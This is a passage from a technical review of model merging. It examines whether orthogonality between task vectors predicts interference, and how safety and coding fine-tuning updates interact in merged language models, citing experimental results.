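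*DisTaC* (2025) expands a merged model's loss and finds that the cross term can have either sign, so it can help as well as harm. Its size may also be a poor guide to interference. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) accepts earlier evidence that the cross term is small at each layer, but argues that its direction causes the interference more than its magnitude does.

The term τ₁·H(x)τ₂ is also roughly the amount by which τ₁ changes the first-order effect of τ₂. In the product example, the gradient is (0, 0) at the starting weights and (0, 1) after we add τ₁. We therefore get 0 if we compute the effect of τ₂ at the starting weights, but the correct answer, 1, if we compute it at the model that will receive τ₂.

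Hidekel and Raviv ran this comparison on real models fine-tuned on one task. They added a fraction of another task's vector to each model and recorded how its outputs changed on the first task's inputs. They then predicted the change using gradients from the receiving model and, separately, from the pre-trained model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes, where 1 means the same direction.

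| Model | Gradient at the receiving model | Gradient at the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, six tasks | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| RoBERTa-base with LoRA, three tasks | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-410M with LoRA, five tasks | 0.92 | 0.23–0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B with LoRA, two pairs | 0.97–0.98 | 0.53–0.54 |

For image models, the gradient at the pre-trained weights is nearly useless for predicting how a second vector will affect a fine-tuned model. It is more useful for the two Pythia models, which generate text, though Hidekel and Raviv describe all the language results as pilots. The CLIP results in the table and some of the language results use only a fraction of the second vector. When Hidekel and Raviv added the whole vector in CLIP ViT-B/32, the better prediction fell from 0.95 to 0.74.

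The software company adds its whole update to a model that has none of it yet, and the closest experiment is discouraging. Hidekel and Raviv also built receiving models with only 30% of their own task vector, closer to the pre-trained weights. For these models, the prediction from the receiving model's own gradient scored 0.83 for a fifth of the second vector and 0.37 for all of it. They did not test a receiver with 0%, but predictions for a full vector got steadily worse as the receiver approached 0%. If this carries over to language models, even an update orthogonal to all the relevant gradients could change outputs substantially through higher-order terms.

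Orthogonal changes can also affect one another through the merging rule. *Orthogonal Yet Coupled* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each task vector into two orthogonal parts, one that reorients the pre-trained weight matrix and one that alters its structure. If the merge adds task vectors with fixed coefficients, the split makes no difference. But under some rules, how the vectors are combined depends on their values. TIES, for example, finds the prevailing sign of the change at each weight and discards the updates with the opposite sign. If the reorienting part is (1, 1) and the structural part is (−3, 3), they are orthogonal, but their sum is (−2, 4), so the structural part has reversed the sign of the task vector's change to the first weight.

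In an experiment with five specialist versions of Llama-3.1-8B, strengthening the structural part increasingly changed how TIES merged the other part, even though the experimenters held that part fixed. Merging the parts separately gave better average scores on code and mathematics at every non-zero strength they tried. This coupling is a problem for merging, but it happens in the rule that chooses the weights, so it isn't evidence of spillover and can't affect a company that deploys a single update without merging.

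### Why a small cosine is weak evidence

A cosine of 0.02 between two task vectors looks negligible, but for a model with seven billion weights it is almost 1,700 times larger than chance would typically produce. A random vector's squared cosines with n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its average squared cosine with any one direction is 1/n. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√n, which is 0.000012 for seven billion weights.

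So the two updates have something in common, and it may be larger than you would expect from a cosine of 0.02. Suppose each update puts 2% of its squared length along one shared direction and the rest along directions of its own. The cosine between them is then 0.02, but each update's component along the shared direction is 14% of its length. If refusals are sensitive to that direction, both updates will change refusals.

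A cosine also leaves out scale. The first-order effect of an update is its length times the gradient's length times the cosine between them. With an update of length 5 and a gradient of length 100, a cosine of 0.002 is enough to move the output by 1. This applies to the angle that matters, between the update and the gradient, so the angle between two updates is further removed still. (In CLIP, that angle barely tracked the accuracy lost when Hidekel and Raviv added one vector to another task's model.)

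The similarity expected by chance depends on the measure. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes behind a reasoning model and an instruction-following model, both built from the same Qwen2.5 base. For each weight matrix, they took the 16 strongest output directions of each change and averaged the cosines of the angles between the two sets. The average was almost always below 0.1, which they took as a sign of little interference. But two random sets of 16 directions in 1,500 dimensions, roughly the width of the smallest model they used, would score about 0.09. A value near 0.1 can therefore be close to chance on this measure, while a cosine of 0.02 between two full task vectors is far above what chance would produce.

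Plain merging could still disrupt the reasoning model's output. For example, the merged model might omit the marker that ends its reasoning, so that the reasoning runs into the answer. Huang and colleagues also prove that orthogonal weight changes can still change outputs. Sixteen input directions and 16 output directions allow 256 independent changes to a matrix, or 256 × K for K matrices. If the outputs to be protected impose more than 256 × K independent conditions, then in general no non-zero change of this kind satisfies them all, even to first order. The proof doesn't estimate the damage, and it doesn't depend on the angle between the two models' updates.

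Trained updates also act differently from random ones of the same size. Hidekel and Raviv computed the gradient at weights some distance from the receiving model. After a random move as long as the model's own task vector, the predictions were almost as good, with the cosine falling from 0.949 to 0.945. Moving the same distance back along that task vector, to the pre-trained weights, reduced the cosine to 0.12. A calculation that treats updates as random, like the reassuring one that Springer and colleagues reject, therefore misses how much the fine-tuning direction disturbs the gradients in CLIP.

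### Weighting directions by how much the inputs use them

A better definition of orthogonality has to take the inputs into account. If we measure damage by a task's loss, it is natural to start from the model fully trained on that task, where the slope of the loss is zero. The damage from a small change Δ is then about ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H now holds the second derivatives of the loss. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) derives its bound on merging error from this expansion. A change of a given size does more damage in directions where the loss curves sharply than in directions where it is nearly flat.

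Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works out a case in which the formula is exact. The model computes fixed features φ(x) and multiplies them by trainable weights, so a change Δ moves the output on x by Δ·φ(x). If the model previously fitted task A perfectly, its new squared error, with the conventional factor of ½, averages

½ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over task A's inputs. Σ is usually called the features' (uncentred) covariance, and records how strongly task A uses each direction in weight space. For the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), with the inputs themselves as features, Σ has 1 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The update (0, 1) costs 0.125, and an equally long update along the first weight costs 0.5.

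The formula also implies that task A keeps its accuracy exactly if ΣΔ = 0, which means that Δ is orthogonal to the features of every input task A can produce. Störk proves that adding several task vectors causes no loss if each meets this condition for all the other tasks.

The condition τ₁ᵀΣτ₂ = 0 could naturally be called covariance-orthogonality, but it is a much weaker property. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy it in the example above, and the second still damages task 1. Störk calls the stronger condition Σ-orthogonality and describes ordinary orthogonality as the special case in which Σ is proportional to the identity matrix. This is correct for the inner product, but ordinary orthogonality does not guarantee the absence of harm even in that case. With inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), Σ is exactly the identity, and the update (0, 1) still raises the first output by 1 and lowers the second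 by 1.

Weighting by the covariance improves merging in a simple setting. In Störk's experiment with rotated digit images and fixed random features, the covariance-weighted merge left a residual loss of 0.032, compared with 0.38 for a merge without the weighting. Its accuracy was 88.5%, against 90.3% for separate models.

For deep networks, whose features change during training, Störk replaces Σ with the average curvature of task A's loss along the path from the old weights to the new ones. The identity is again exact, but estimating this average requires evaluating task A's loss at several points along the path. A provider hoping to avoid refusal tests on the updated model would therefore have to run them on several partly updated models.

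If two tasks use the same feature direction but need different outputs along it, no single set of weights can satisfy both. In one of Störk's simulations, ordinary training on task B raised task A's loss by 13.94. Restricting the update to directions that task A doesn't use kept task A intact but left task B with a loss of 13.94. A model's refusal to write malware conflicts with a coding update in much the same way if the customer's data trains it to comply with every coding request. The geometry of the update can help determine which behavior is lost, but it can't preserve both.

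### Capabilities that overlap

Neural networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions for different features can't all be orthogonal. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) asks whether two overlapping capabilities can be separated by splitting the weight changes into orthogonal parts and filtering them. It measures the overlap between two weight directions u and v as the average over inputs of uᵀJ(x)ᵀJ(x)v, where J(x) is now the Jacobian of a whole layer's activations. Two directions overlap when they tend to push the activations the same way, or opposite ways, on the same inputs.

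Suppose the directions for two capabilities both have length 1 on this measure and overlap by γ, and that filtering the weights with an orthogonal projection changes each direction by at most a fraction ε. By the theorem, the remaining overlap is at least γ − 2ε − ε². With γ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, the remaining overlap is at least about 0.2. Removing all of the overlap would require changing at least one direction by 14% or more.

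The result is sound, but it supports only limited conclusions. When the overlap is 0.02, the minimum distortion is about 1%, which might be acceptable. The proof relies only on orthogonal projections leaving both directions nearly unchanged, so the same bound would apply to any other edit that did so. The proof also assumes that activations respond linearly to the weights and that each capability has a single direction. The overlap is an inner product like τ₁ᵀΣτ₂, so reducing it to zero would not show that the capabilities had stopped interfering.

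Zhang and colleagues propose to separate capabilities with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each task vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Their method averaged 31.6 on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following. With the rest of the method unchanged, replacing the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an orthogonal decomposition, gave an average of 30.8, and replacing it with a random projection gave 31.0. The 0.6-point lead over a random projection is little evidence that separating superposed capabilities explains the improvement.

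### Checking the gradients directly

In principle, the provider could check the coding update directly against the gradients of the refusal score, without comparing it to other updates. Liu and colleagues train task vectors to be more orthogonal to one another, but the first-order formula requires only one task vector. The provider would compute τ·J(x) on a set of dangerous requests and see whether it was close to zero.

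This would be a more relevant check, but it needs about as many prompts as ordinary testing. With 300 prompts and one score per prompt, the provider gets 300 gradients in a space of seven billion dimensions. An update can be orthogonal to all of them and still have a large effect on the next prompt. So a clean result on all 300, like 300 refusals in a row, can't statistically rule out a large effect on up to about 1% of such requests.

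The check may save some computing time on each prompt, because writing a long answer takes many passes through the model. On Pythia-1.4B, Hidekel and Raviv needed 14.6 seconds to compute a first-order effect and 6.2 seconds for an ordinary pass. But a change in the score of one word is very different from a change in what the model goes on to write. In their pilot on Pythia-410M, the first-order predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with changes in the model's loss on fixed text, but a correlation of 0.02 with the deterioration of text that the model generated freely.

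## Does the angle between task vectors predict how well models merge?

The angle between two task vectors does not determine whether they interfere, but it could still be useful for predicting interference if, in practice, vectors closer to orthogonal tend to interfere less. The evidence is mixed. Forcing the vectors for eight image tasks into closer alignment ruined the merged model. But among ordinary fine-tuned models, whose task vectors are usually close to orthogonal already, differences in angle explain almost none of the differences in how well they merge.

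### Nearly orthogonal vectors often merge well

*DivMerge* reports that cosine similarities between task vectors are typically close to zero, and takes this as a sign that the tasks are disentangled enough to merge. Its main experiments used seven copies of the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, each fine-tuned on a different task from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Averaging two copies kept around 90% of the accuracy each had on its own task, but averaging all seven kept only 60.5%. Merging the same seven with a coefficient chosen separately for each task vector at each layer kept 93.1%. The angles between the vectors were the same in both seven-way merges, so they can't explain the 33-point gap.

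Studies that merge models trained with reinforcement learning rarely compare the result with a model trained on all the tasks at once. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) makes that comparison on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. McClendon used reinforcement learning to train three LoRA versions of Qwen3-8B, including one specialist trained on the easiest tasks, another trained on harder ones, and a joint model trained on both. On 168 new tasks, two merges of the specialists completed 14.3% and 15.5%, the joint model 16.1%, and the original model 6.6%.

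The specialists' task vectors had cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.10. To check that these values were not just a by-product of LoRA's low rank, McClendon compared them with the cosine similarity between random LoRA updates, which was below 0.0001, and between two checkpoints of the same training run, which was about 0.8. The comparison shows that the specialists had learned something in common, though the angle reflects little of it.

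A tie on 168 tasks is weak evidence that merging is as good as joint training, since the 95% confidence interval for the joint model runs from 10.7% to 21.4%. On a finer score that gives partial credit, the joint model got 0.54 and the merges got 0.45 and 0.46, a gap too large to be explained by chance in which tasks were chosen. McClendon warns against reading much into that gap, partly because each model was trained only once. The study tested only one pair of specialists, so it can show that a small cosine and a fairly successful merge occurred together, but not that one predicts the other.

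Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, trained LoRA modules for GPT-2 Small on questions about mathematics, medicine and finance. They added the modules together in several combinations and compared the perplexity of each sum with that of a single module trained on the pooled data. They summarized the angle between modules as the root mean square of the cosines across 36 adapted matrices.

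| Modules added | Cosine (root mean square) | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics + medicine | 0.051 | −9% |
| Mathematics + finance | 0.058 | +5% |
| Finance + medicine | 0.071 | +28% |

The pairs with larger cosines merged worse, as the orthogonality account predicts. But there are only three pairs, and the researchers' straight-line fit implies that perfectly orthogonal modules would reduce perplexity by an impossible 106%. The pattern also did not hold when they added a third domain to a module already trained on two. One such combination had a cosine of 0.071, the same as finance and medicine, and its perplexity rose by 87%. All of these cosines are small in absolute terms, but about 55 to 75 times what chance would produce in matrices of this size.

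### Changing the angle on purpose

The best evidence that orthogonality matters comes from an experiment that changed it. In *Multi-Task Model Merging via Adaptive Weight Disentanglement*, Xiong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) took the task vectors for the eight usual CLIP tasks and searched for a single vector, δ, that would make them as close to orthogonal as possible when subtracted from each one. They penalized the length of δ so that each fine-tuned model would still work. They then searched for a δ that made the vectors more similar instead. Average accuracy was as follows:

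| Task vectors | ViT-B/32, single tasks | ViT-B/32, merged | ViT-L/14, single tasks | ViT-L/14, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.8% | 69.1% | 94.2% | 84.5% |
| More orthogonal | 90.9% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 87.5% |
| Less orthogonal | 90.6% | 31.8% | 94.4% | 55.5% |

Xiong and colleagues' intervention on the task vectors hardly changed the specialists but changed the merged models a lot. Merging the less orthogonal ViT-B/32 vectors lowered the score to 31.8%, well below the 48.0% that CLIP scores without fine-tuning. An intervention like this is much stronger evidence than a correlation across models.

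It is less clear that the angle itself caused the loss of accuracy. A single specialist contains δ once, but a merge of eight contains it eight times, multiplied by the merging coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.3, the lowest in the group's usual search, the merged model has moved by 2.4δ. Even if δ does no harm, 2.4δ could easily do so. More generally, eight orthogonal vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 2.8, while eight identical ones add up to a vector of length 8, so aligned vectors move the merged model much further from its starting weights. A smaller coefficient might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

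The derivation behind the method doesn't settle the matter. Xiong and colleagues start from the first-order effect of the other vectors on task i's loss, then replace the gradient of that loss with a negative multiple of τᵢ, because a task vector is roughly an accumulation of downhill steps. The change in loss becomes

kᵢ(λ₁τᵢ·τ₁ + λ₂τᵢ·τ₂ + …), with kᵢ < 0,

where the sum runs over the other tasks and the λs are merging coefficients. If all the vectors are orthogonal, the change is zero. But if they point in similar directions, the products are positive and the formula predicts that the loss will fall, so that the merge would beat the specialist. The experiment found the opposite. Something outside the first-order formula must have caused the collapse, and moving too far along a shared direction is a plausible candidate.

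Outside image classification, the gain from extra orthogonality was smaller or less consistent. On eight GLUE tasks, the treatment raised the merged score from 67.8% to 68.3% of the specialists' level for the language model RoBERTa-Base, and from 70.9% to 74.5% for RoBERTa-Large.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, went further and made the outputs of merged modules exactly orthogonal. They used 30 LoRA modules for the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, each trained on one concept, such as a particular object. For every pair, they restricted the first module to a random half of the entries in a layer's output and the second to the other half, so their contributions could not overlap. As a control, they also zeroed half of each module's entries independently, which allows overlap.

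If orthogonality separates concepts, the orthogonal version should show both objects more faithfully than the control. Five raters, deciding by majority vote, preferred it in 52.7% of comparisons, a slight edge that matched a slight difference in image quality. Simply adding the modules beat the orthogonal version in 81.3% of comparisons, apparently because zeroing half of each module's output made the pictures worse. Orthogonality probably helped so little in part because each layer mixes all the entries it receives, so contributions that are separate in one layer combine in the next. This mixing also happens in language models, though image generation is very different from chat.

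### Can the angle pick out the pairs that merge well?

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 28 measures that might predict which models merge well. They fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and recorded the share of single-task accuracy that each merge kept. The methods were plain task arithmetic, averaging, TIES, DARE (which randomly drops entries of each task vector and enlarges the rest) and Task Singular Vectors, or TSV (which makes the main directions of the updates orthogonal before merging). The table gives the correlation between some of the measures and the accuracy kept, for ViT-B/16.

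| Measure | Task arithmetic | Averaging | TSV | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between task vectors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Distance between task vectors | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Distance between loss gradients | −0.10 | −0.26 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.25 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

With 190 pairs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.14 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The cosine's correlation with how well models merge is well below that for every method, and it explains less than 1% of the variation. Under the orthogonality account, larger cosines should also go with worse merges, but the correlation has the opposite sign.

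No single measure worked for every method, so Zhou and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of all 28 and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting. Its predictions correlated with the outcomes at an average of 0.54 for ViT-B/16 and 0.65 for ViT-B/32. Removing the gradient measures lowered these correlations by 0.15 and 0.13, while removing all five measures of task-vector geometry lowered them by only about 0.01.

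That last comparison slightly overstates how redundant the angle is, because the predictor's inputs still included the angle in another form. The researchers kept a second group of measures, based on the singular values of a matrix whose two rows are the task vectors, and those values depend only on the vectors' lengths and the angle between them. But removing that second group slightly improved the predictions, and given the cosine's own correlations, neither group could contribute much.

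The distance between task vectors was a more consistent predictor. Its weight was negative for all five methods on both models, and for TIES on ViT-B/16, dropping the geometry measures lowered predictive performance by 0.08. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of similar updates, but a simpler reading is that models merge better when they stay closer to their starting weights. The squared distance between two vectors is ‖τ₁‖² + ‖τ₂‖² − 2τ₁·τ₂, and the last term almost vanishes when the vectors are nearly orthogonal. The distance then mostly measures how far the two models moved from their starting weights, regardless of direction. In a small follow-up experiment, the researchers penalised large training steps, and the resulting models kept 0.41 points more accuracy when merged.

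These findings are compatible with the collapse that Xiong and colleagues produced, since that experiment pushed the cosines well outside the range that ordinary fine-tuning gives, whereas Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of updates without altering them. Strong alignment between updates may well be a warning sign. But among pairs that are already nearly orthogonal, using a smaller cosine to pick the safer merge would be little better than guessing.

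### Merging collapse in language models

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, use "merging collapse" for cases where models that work well separately lose their abilities when combined. They merged 25 randomly chosen groups of eight LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. In two-thirds of the groups, performance on at least one task fell by more than 30%, and only one group kept performance on every task within 10% of the original.

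The damage was uneven. When they averaged eight versions of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on GLUE tasks, accuracy on film-review sentiment fell from 97.1% to 95.1%, while accuracy on WNLI, which tests what a pronoun refers to, fell from 84.5% to 12.7%. Guessing would score about 50% on WNLI, so the merged model was getting the answers systematically wrong. Across five merging methods, the choice of task had a highly significant effect on the loss, and the choice of method had no detectable effect. Their conclusion that some tasks are inherently incompatible seems too strong, because *DivMerge* kept 93% of accuracy on seven of the same eight tasks by learning its coefficients from examples, though it left out WNLI.

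Cao, Ran and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists to find out what predicts the damage. They compared the losses with four measures of conflict between weights, including the average cosine, and with the similarity of the models' hidden states, which are the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. To measure that similarity, they ran each specialist on five examples from every task and calculated how far apart the hidden states were in the last layer.

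The cosine was not significantly related to the loss for any method, with p-values from 0.26 to 0.64. Hidden-state similarity was significantly related to the loss for four of the five methods, with p-values of 0.006 or less. The exception was DARE, whose results were erratic throughout.

With only 28 pairs, a p-value above 0.05 doesn't rule out a relationship. The cosine's lowest p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 in magnitude, and a correlation of 0.5 is also consistent with the data. The p-values for hidden states correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so hidden states do look like a better predictor, but a single task may account for much of that. WNLI, which appears in seven of the 28 pairs, had by far the least similar hidden states and the worst losses when all eight models were merged.

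The accompanying theorem adds less than it seems to. If two specialists' hidden states on some input are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's hidden state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them. This is simple geometry and a sensible reason to measure the distance. Cao, Ran and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far a well-chosen merge must be from its specialists, but they assume that every weighted average of the models has a low training loss, which comes close to assuming that merging works. The theorem also doesn't establish how far a hidden state can move before the answer changes.

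Still, two quite different studies, one on images and one on text, found that the better predictors came from running the models on examples. Activations, hidden states and loss gradients depend on inputs, unlike the angle between task vectors. This is a problem for a provider who hopes to avoid testing, because these measures need inputs from the tasks that might be damaged. The studies above needed few examples (ten per task for Zhou and colleagues), but only because the aim was to rank pairs of models by average accuracy, which is much easier than detecting a rare failure.

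### Overlap between singular vectors

A cosine treats each task vector as one long list of numbers and ignores the fact that most of them belong to matrices. A singular value decomposition uses that structure. It splits the change to a weight matrix into separate terms,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in order of strength. Each term picks out the part of the layer's input that lies along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds the result to the layer's output along u. The vs are called right singular vectors and the us left singular vectors, but "input directions" and "output directions" are easier to remember.

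Now take the k strongest input directions of two updates, A and B, and make them the columns of two matrices, V_A and V_B. One of the measures that Zhou and colleagues use is

overlap = (1/k)‖V_AᵀV_B‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if every input direction of A is orthogonal to every one of B, and 1 if the two sets span the same subspace. Random directions in n dimensions would give k/n on average, so with k = 10 and 768 dimensions, chance is about 0.013.

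Suppose update A is u₁v₁ᵀ and update B is u₂v₁ᵀ, with u₁ and u₂ orthogonal. The cosine between them is zero, but the overlap is 1 because both act on the same input direction. B will therefore change the layer's output on every input that A acts on. If B were u₁v₂ᵀ instead, with v₂ orthogonal to v₁, the cosine would again be zero, but B would do nothing to an input lying along v₁. The overlap can therefore distinguish two cases that have the same cosine. A task is protected when the other update is orthogonal to the features of the task's inputs. Zero overlap is closer to this condition than zero cosine is, but it doesn't guarantee it, because those inputs will also have components along directions that A's update never touched.

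This difference matters in real models. McClendon notes that in the work on Iso-CTS, a merging method, cosine correlated only weakly with the benefit of merging, and that task vectors with a small cosine can still overlap substantially in their strongest directions. McClendon lists this as a limitation of the AppWorld result, which rests on the cosine alone.

In the weighted sum that Zhou and colleagues fitted, greater overlap between the strongest input directions predicted better merges for all five methods, the opposite of what we would expect if overlap meant interference. The weight on this overlap was largest for TSV, the method designed to remove it. They suggest that two updates interfere less destructively when their main input directions are aligned.

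For example, suppose two tasks both require one-word answers, and both updates contain the same term, u₁v₁ᵀ, that shortens the model's replies. Averaging the updates keeps this term at full strength and halves everything they don't share. If one task requires short answers and the other long ones, the second update might contain −u₁v₁ᵀ, and the two terms would cancel in the average. The overlap of input directions is 1 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the output directions or the signs.

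However, the evidence that sharing helps is thin. On its own, overlap between the strongest right singular vectors had almost no correlation with the accuracy kept (−0.07 to 0.06). The benefit appears only after the predictor adjusts for the other measures, many of which are related to one another. Overlap between the ten weakest input directions did correlate with success, at 0.28 for TIES and 0.21 for task arithmetic, but nobody has a convincing explanation for this. Singular vectors describe an update better than a single angle does, but they predict merging success only modestly better.

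### Behaviour outside the merged tasks

Nearly all of these benchmarks score a merged model, usually by accuracy, on the tasks its component models were fine-tuned for. None of the studies measured refusals, honesty or how a model treats someone in distress. Three of them include results on tasks that an update wasn't trained on, though the researchers collected those results for other reasons.

*DivMerge* reports how each GLUE specialist scored on the other specialists' tasks. On recognising duplicate questions, the model fine-tuned on film-review sentiment scored 71.2%, and the one fine-tuned to judge whether a passage answers a question scored 39.2%. Both started from the same weights and ended 32 points apart, so whatever the original model scored, fine-tuning must have changed at least one model's accuracy by 16 points or more on a task it had not trained on. Some of this change may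 be due to answers in the wrong format, but that would still be spillover.

In McClendon's experiment, the original model solved 9 of the 57 easiest tasks. The specialist trained on the easiest tasks solved 18, and the specialist trained on harder tasks solved 17. These are small numbers, but the two updates seem to have had much the same effect on the easy tasks, even though they were about 85 degrees apart. A wide angle between two updates is therefore poor evidence that they change different behaviour.

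Xiong and colleagues ran the most direct test. They twice merged six of their eight tasks and tested the merged model on the two left out. They compared their method only with ordinary merging, but they also report the original CLIP model's scores for the same network, ViT-B/16.

| Task left out of the merge | Original CLIP | Ordinary merge | More orthogonal merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 54.5% | 43.9% | 44.6% |
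| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 51.7% | 87.5% | 87.7% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 65.7% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 52.0% | 67.7% | 68.6% |

Accuracy rose sharply on both digit tasks, probably because each merge included the other set of digits. It fell by about 10 points on both satellite images and aerial scenes, even though each of those merges also included the other set. Making the task vectors more orthogonal recovered 0.7 of those points on satellite images and 2.2 on aerial scenes.

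## How much do safety updates and skill updates interfere when they are combined?

A coding update interferes more with a safety update than with a mathematics update. Even so, the interference, measured as the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects, is often small. It also does not account for all the damage. Removing it did not repair badly damaged merged models, and one safety score fell steeply when researchers weakened a single update without adding a second.

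### Predicting a merged model from its separate updates

Chencheng Zhu, Xiaoyang Li and Taotao Cai measured the non-additive part directly in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*. They trained separate LoRA updates to Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics, code, general instructions and safe responses to sensitive requests, and later added summarisation and English-to-French translation. They trained each update three times on 3,000 examples, with a different random seed each time.

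For each pair of updates, they varied both coefficients from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2, which gives a 7 × 7 grid of models. The ordinary merge is the point (1, 1). Along two edges of the grid only one update is present, so those edges record what each update does alone at every strength. The other 36 points contain both updates, and the researchers used the edges to predict the output there. Write ℓ(α, β) for the model's logits, the scores it gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The additive prediction is

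ℓ_add = ℓ(α, 0) + ℓ(0, β) − ℓ(0, 0).

For example (with invented numbers), suppose a model starts its answer to a request with either "Sorry" or "Sure". The original model chooses "Sorry" 10% of the time. The safety update alone raises this to 50%, which multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by 9. The coding update alone lowers it from 10% to 5%, which multiplies the odds by about 0.47. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the additive prediction for the merged model is 32%. If the merged model chooses "Sorry" 32% of the time, the updates do not interact on this request.

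To measure the distance between two sets of probabilities, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have nothing in common. The interaction ratio is

R = average JSD(merged, additive prediction) / average JSD(merged, original),

where the averages cover 60 prompts of one kind and all 36 grid points. An R of 5% means that the interaction is a twentieth of the size of the overall change from the original model. The main measurements use only the first token of the answer.

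A short update changes the model less than a long one, which can make it look more additive. To remove this advantage, the researchers rescaled every update to the median length of the original updates, a step they call norm matching.

### Coding with safety, and coding with mathematics

In the 1.5-billion-weight model, R on code prompts was 8.5% for the coding and safety updates and 2.5% for the coding and mathematics updates. This difference comes mostly from the interaction, which was 4.7 times as large for the safety pair, while the overall change was 1.4 times as large. The table gives the difference in percentage points for other prompts and models.

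| Prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +6.2 | +6.0 | +9.5 | +4.9 |
| Instructions | +5.3 | +7.6 | +10.6 | +5.3 |
| Safety | +5.5 | +2.0 | +3.9 | – |
| Mathematics | +0.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 | – |

On code and instruction prompts, the difference is clear in every model and is larger in the 7B model than in the 1.5B model. It was smaller but still present when the researchers trained all the weights of the 0.5B model instead of using LoRA. On mathematics prompts, the difference is close to zero in the two smaller models. The same merged model can therefore depart from additivity on one kind of prompt and follow it closely on another, so no single number describes how much two updates interfere.

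The 8.5% is hard to judge without comparisons. Combining a coding update with a random vector of the same length gave an R of only 0.1% to 0.5%, so trained updates behaved very differently from random ones, as they did in CLIP. Combining two coding updates from different training runs gave 9.3% on code prompts. By this measure, a safety update interacts with a coding update almost as strongly as a second coding update does, although the comparison is imperfect because adding two similar updates also moves the model twice as far in one direction.

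Before training the summarisation and translation updates, the researchers predicted that each would interact more with safety or instructions than with mathematics. That gives eight comparisons between a "high" pair and a "low" pair, and all eight came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompt. This is good evidence that the pattern is real, though weaker than eight independent successes, because the pairs share trained models. The researchers calculate that one of the 12 possible ways of labelling the tasks would have scored eight out of eight, so the p-value is 0.083. All eight comparisons also held on instruction, safety and summarisation prompts on their own, but only four held on code prompts and three on mathematics prompts.

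Some of the highest ratios came from prompts that belonged to neither task. For the safety and translation updates, R was 4.9% on code prompts but 38.7% on summarisation prompts. Testing that merge only on safety and translation would miss the prompts where its behaviour is hardest to predict from the two separate updates.

Ordinary benchmarks detect these effects poorly. When the researchers ran the models' code against unit tests, the safety pair's interaction exceeded the mathematics pair's by 4.1 points on one benchmark (confidence interval −2.4 to 12.6) and by about zero on another.

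### The same prompts in a different template

Chat software usually wraps a user's words in a template, a fixed pattern of text that marks where the request ends and the answer begins. Zhu, Li and Cai tested 60 public coding prompts without a template and with two different ones. Without a template, R was 6.9 points higher for the coding and safety updates than for the coding and mathematics updates. With the template used to train the updates, the difference fell to 0.3 points. With the model's standard chat template, which was not used in that training, the difference rose to 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall.

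Zhu's follow-up, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, attributes the lower R under the training template to a larger denominator, not to less interference. The denominator, which is the overall change from the original model, grew about 13-fold (from 0.025 to 0.32), while the interaction did not shrink. An interaction of 0.002, for example, is 8% of 0.025 but only 0.6% of 0.32. Two other instruction templates had the same effect. Text of similar length without an instruction increased both the interaction and the overall change, so R did not consistently fall.

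A low R is ambiguous evidence that an update is local, because R can be low either when the interaction is small or when the updates have changed the model's output a great deal. Changes outside an update's own task add to the denominator, so more spillover can lower R.

A company that trains and deploys its model with the same template and combines only two updates would at least be in the low-ratio condition. In Zhu's tests with the training template, R averaged 0.3% for two updates, 20% for four and 82% for six.

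### Removing the interaction from a broken merge

If interaction breaks merged models, removing it should repair them. Zhu tested this on a merge of all six updates, each with a coefficient of 1.5. Three versions, one per random seed, scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 on a simple coding test, compared with about 0.9 for models with only the coding update. The test is coarse, and the original model scored 0.96 on it, so it can detect a collapse but not an improvement in skill.

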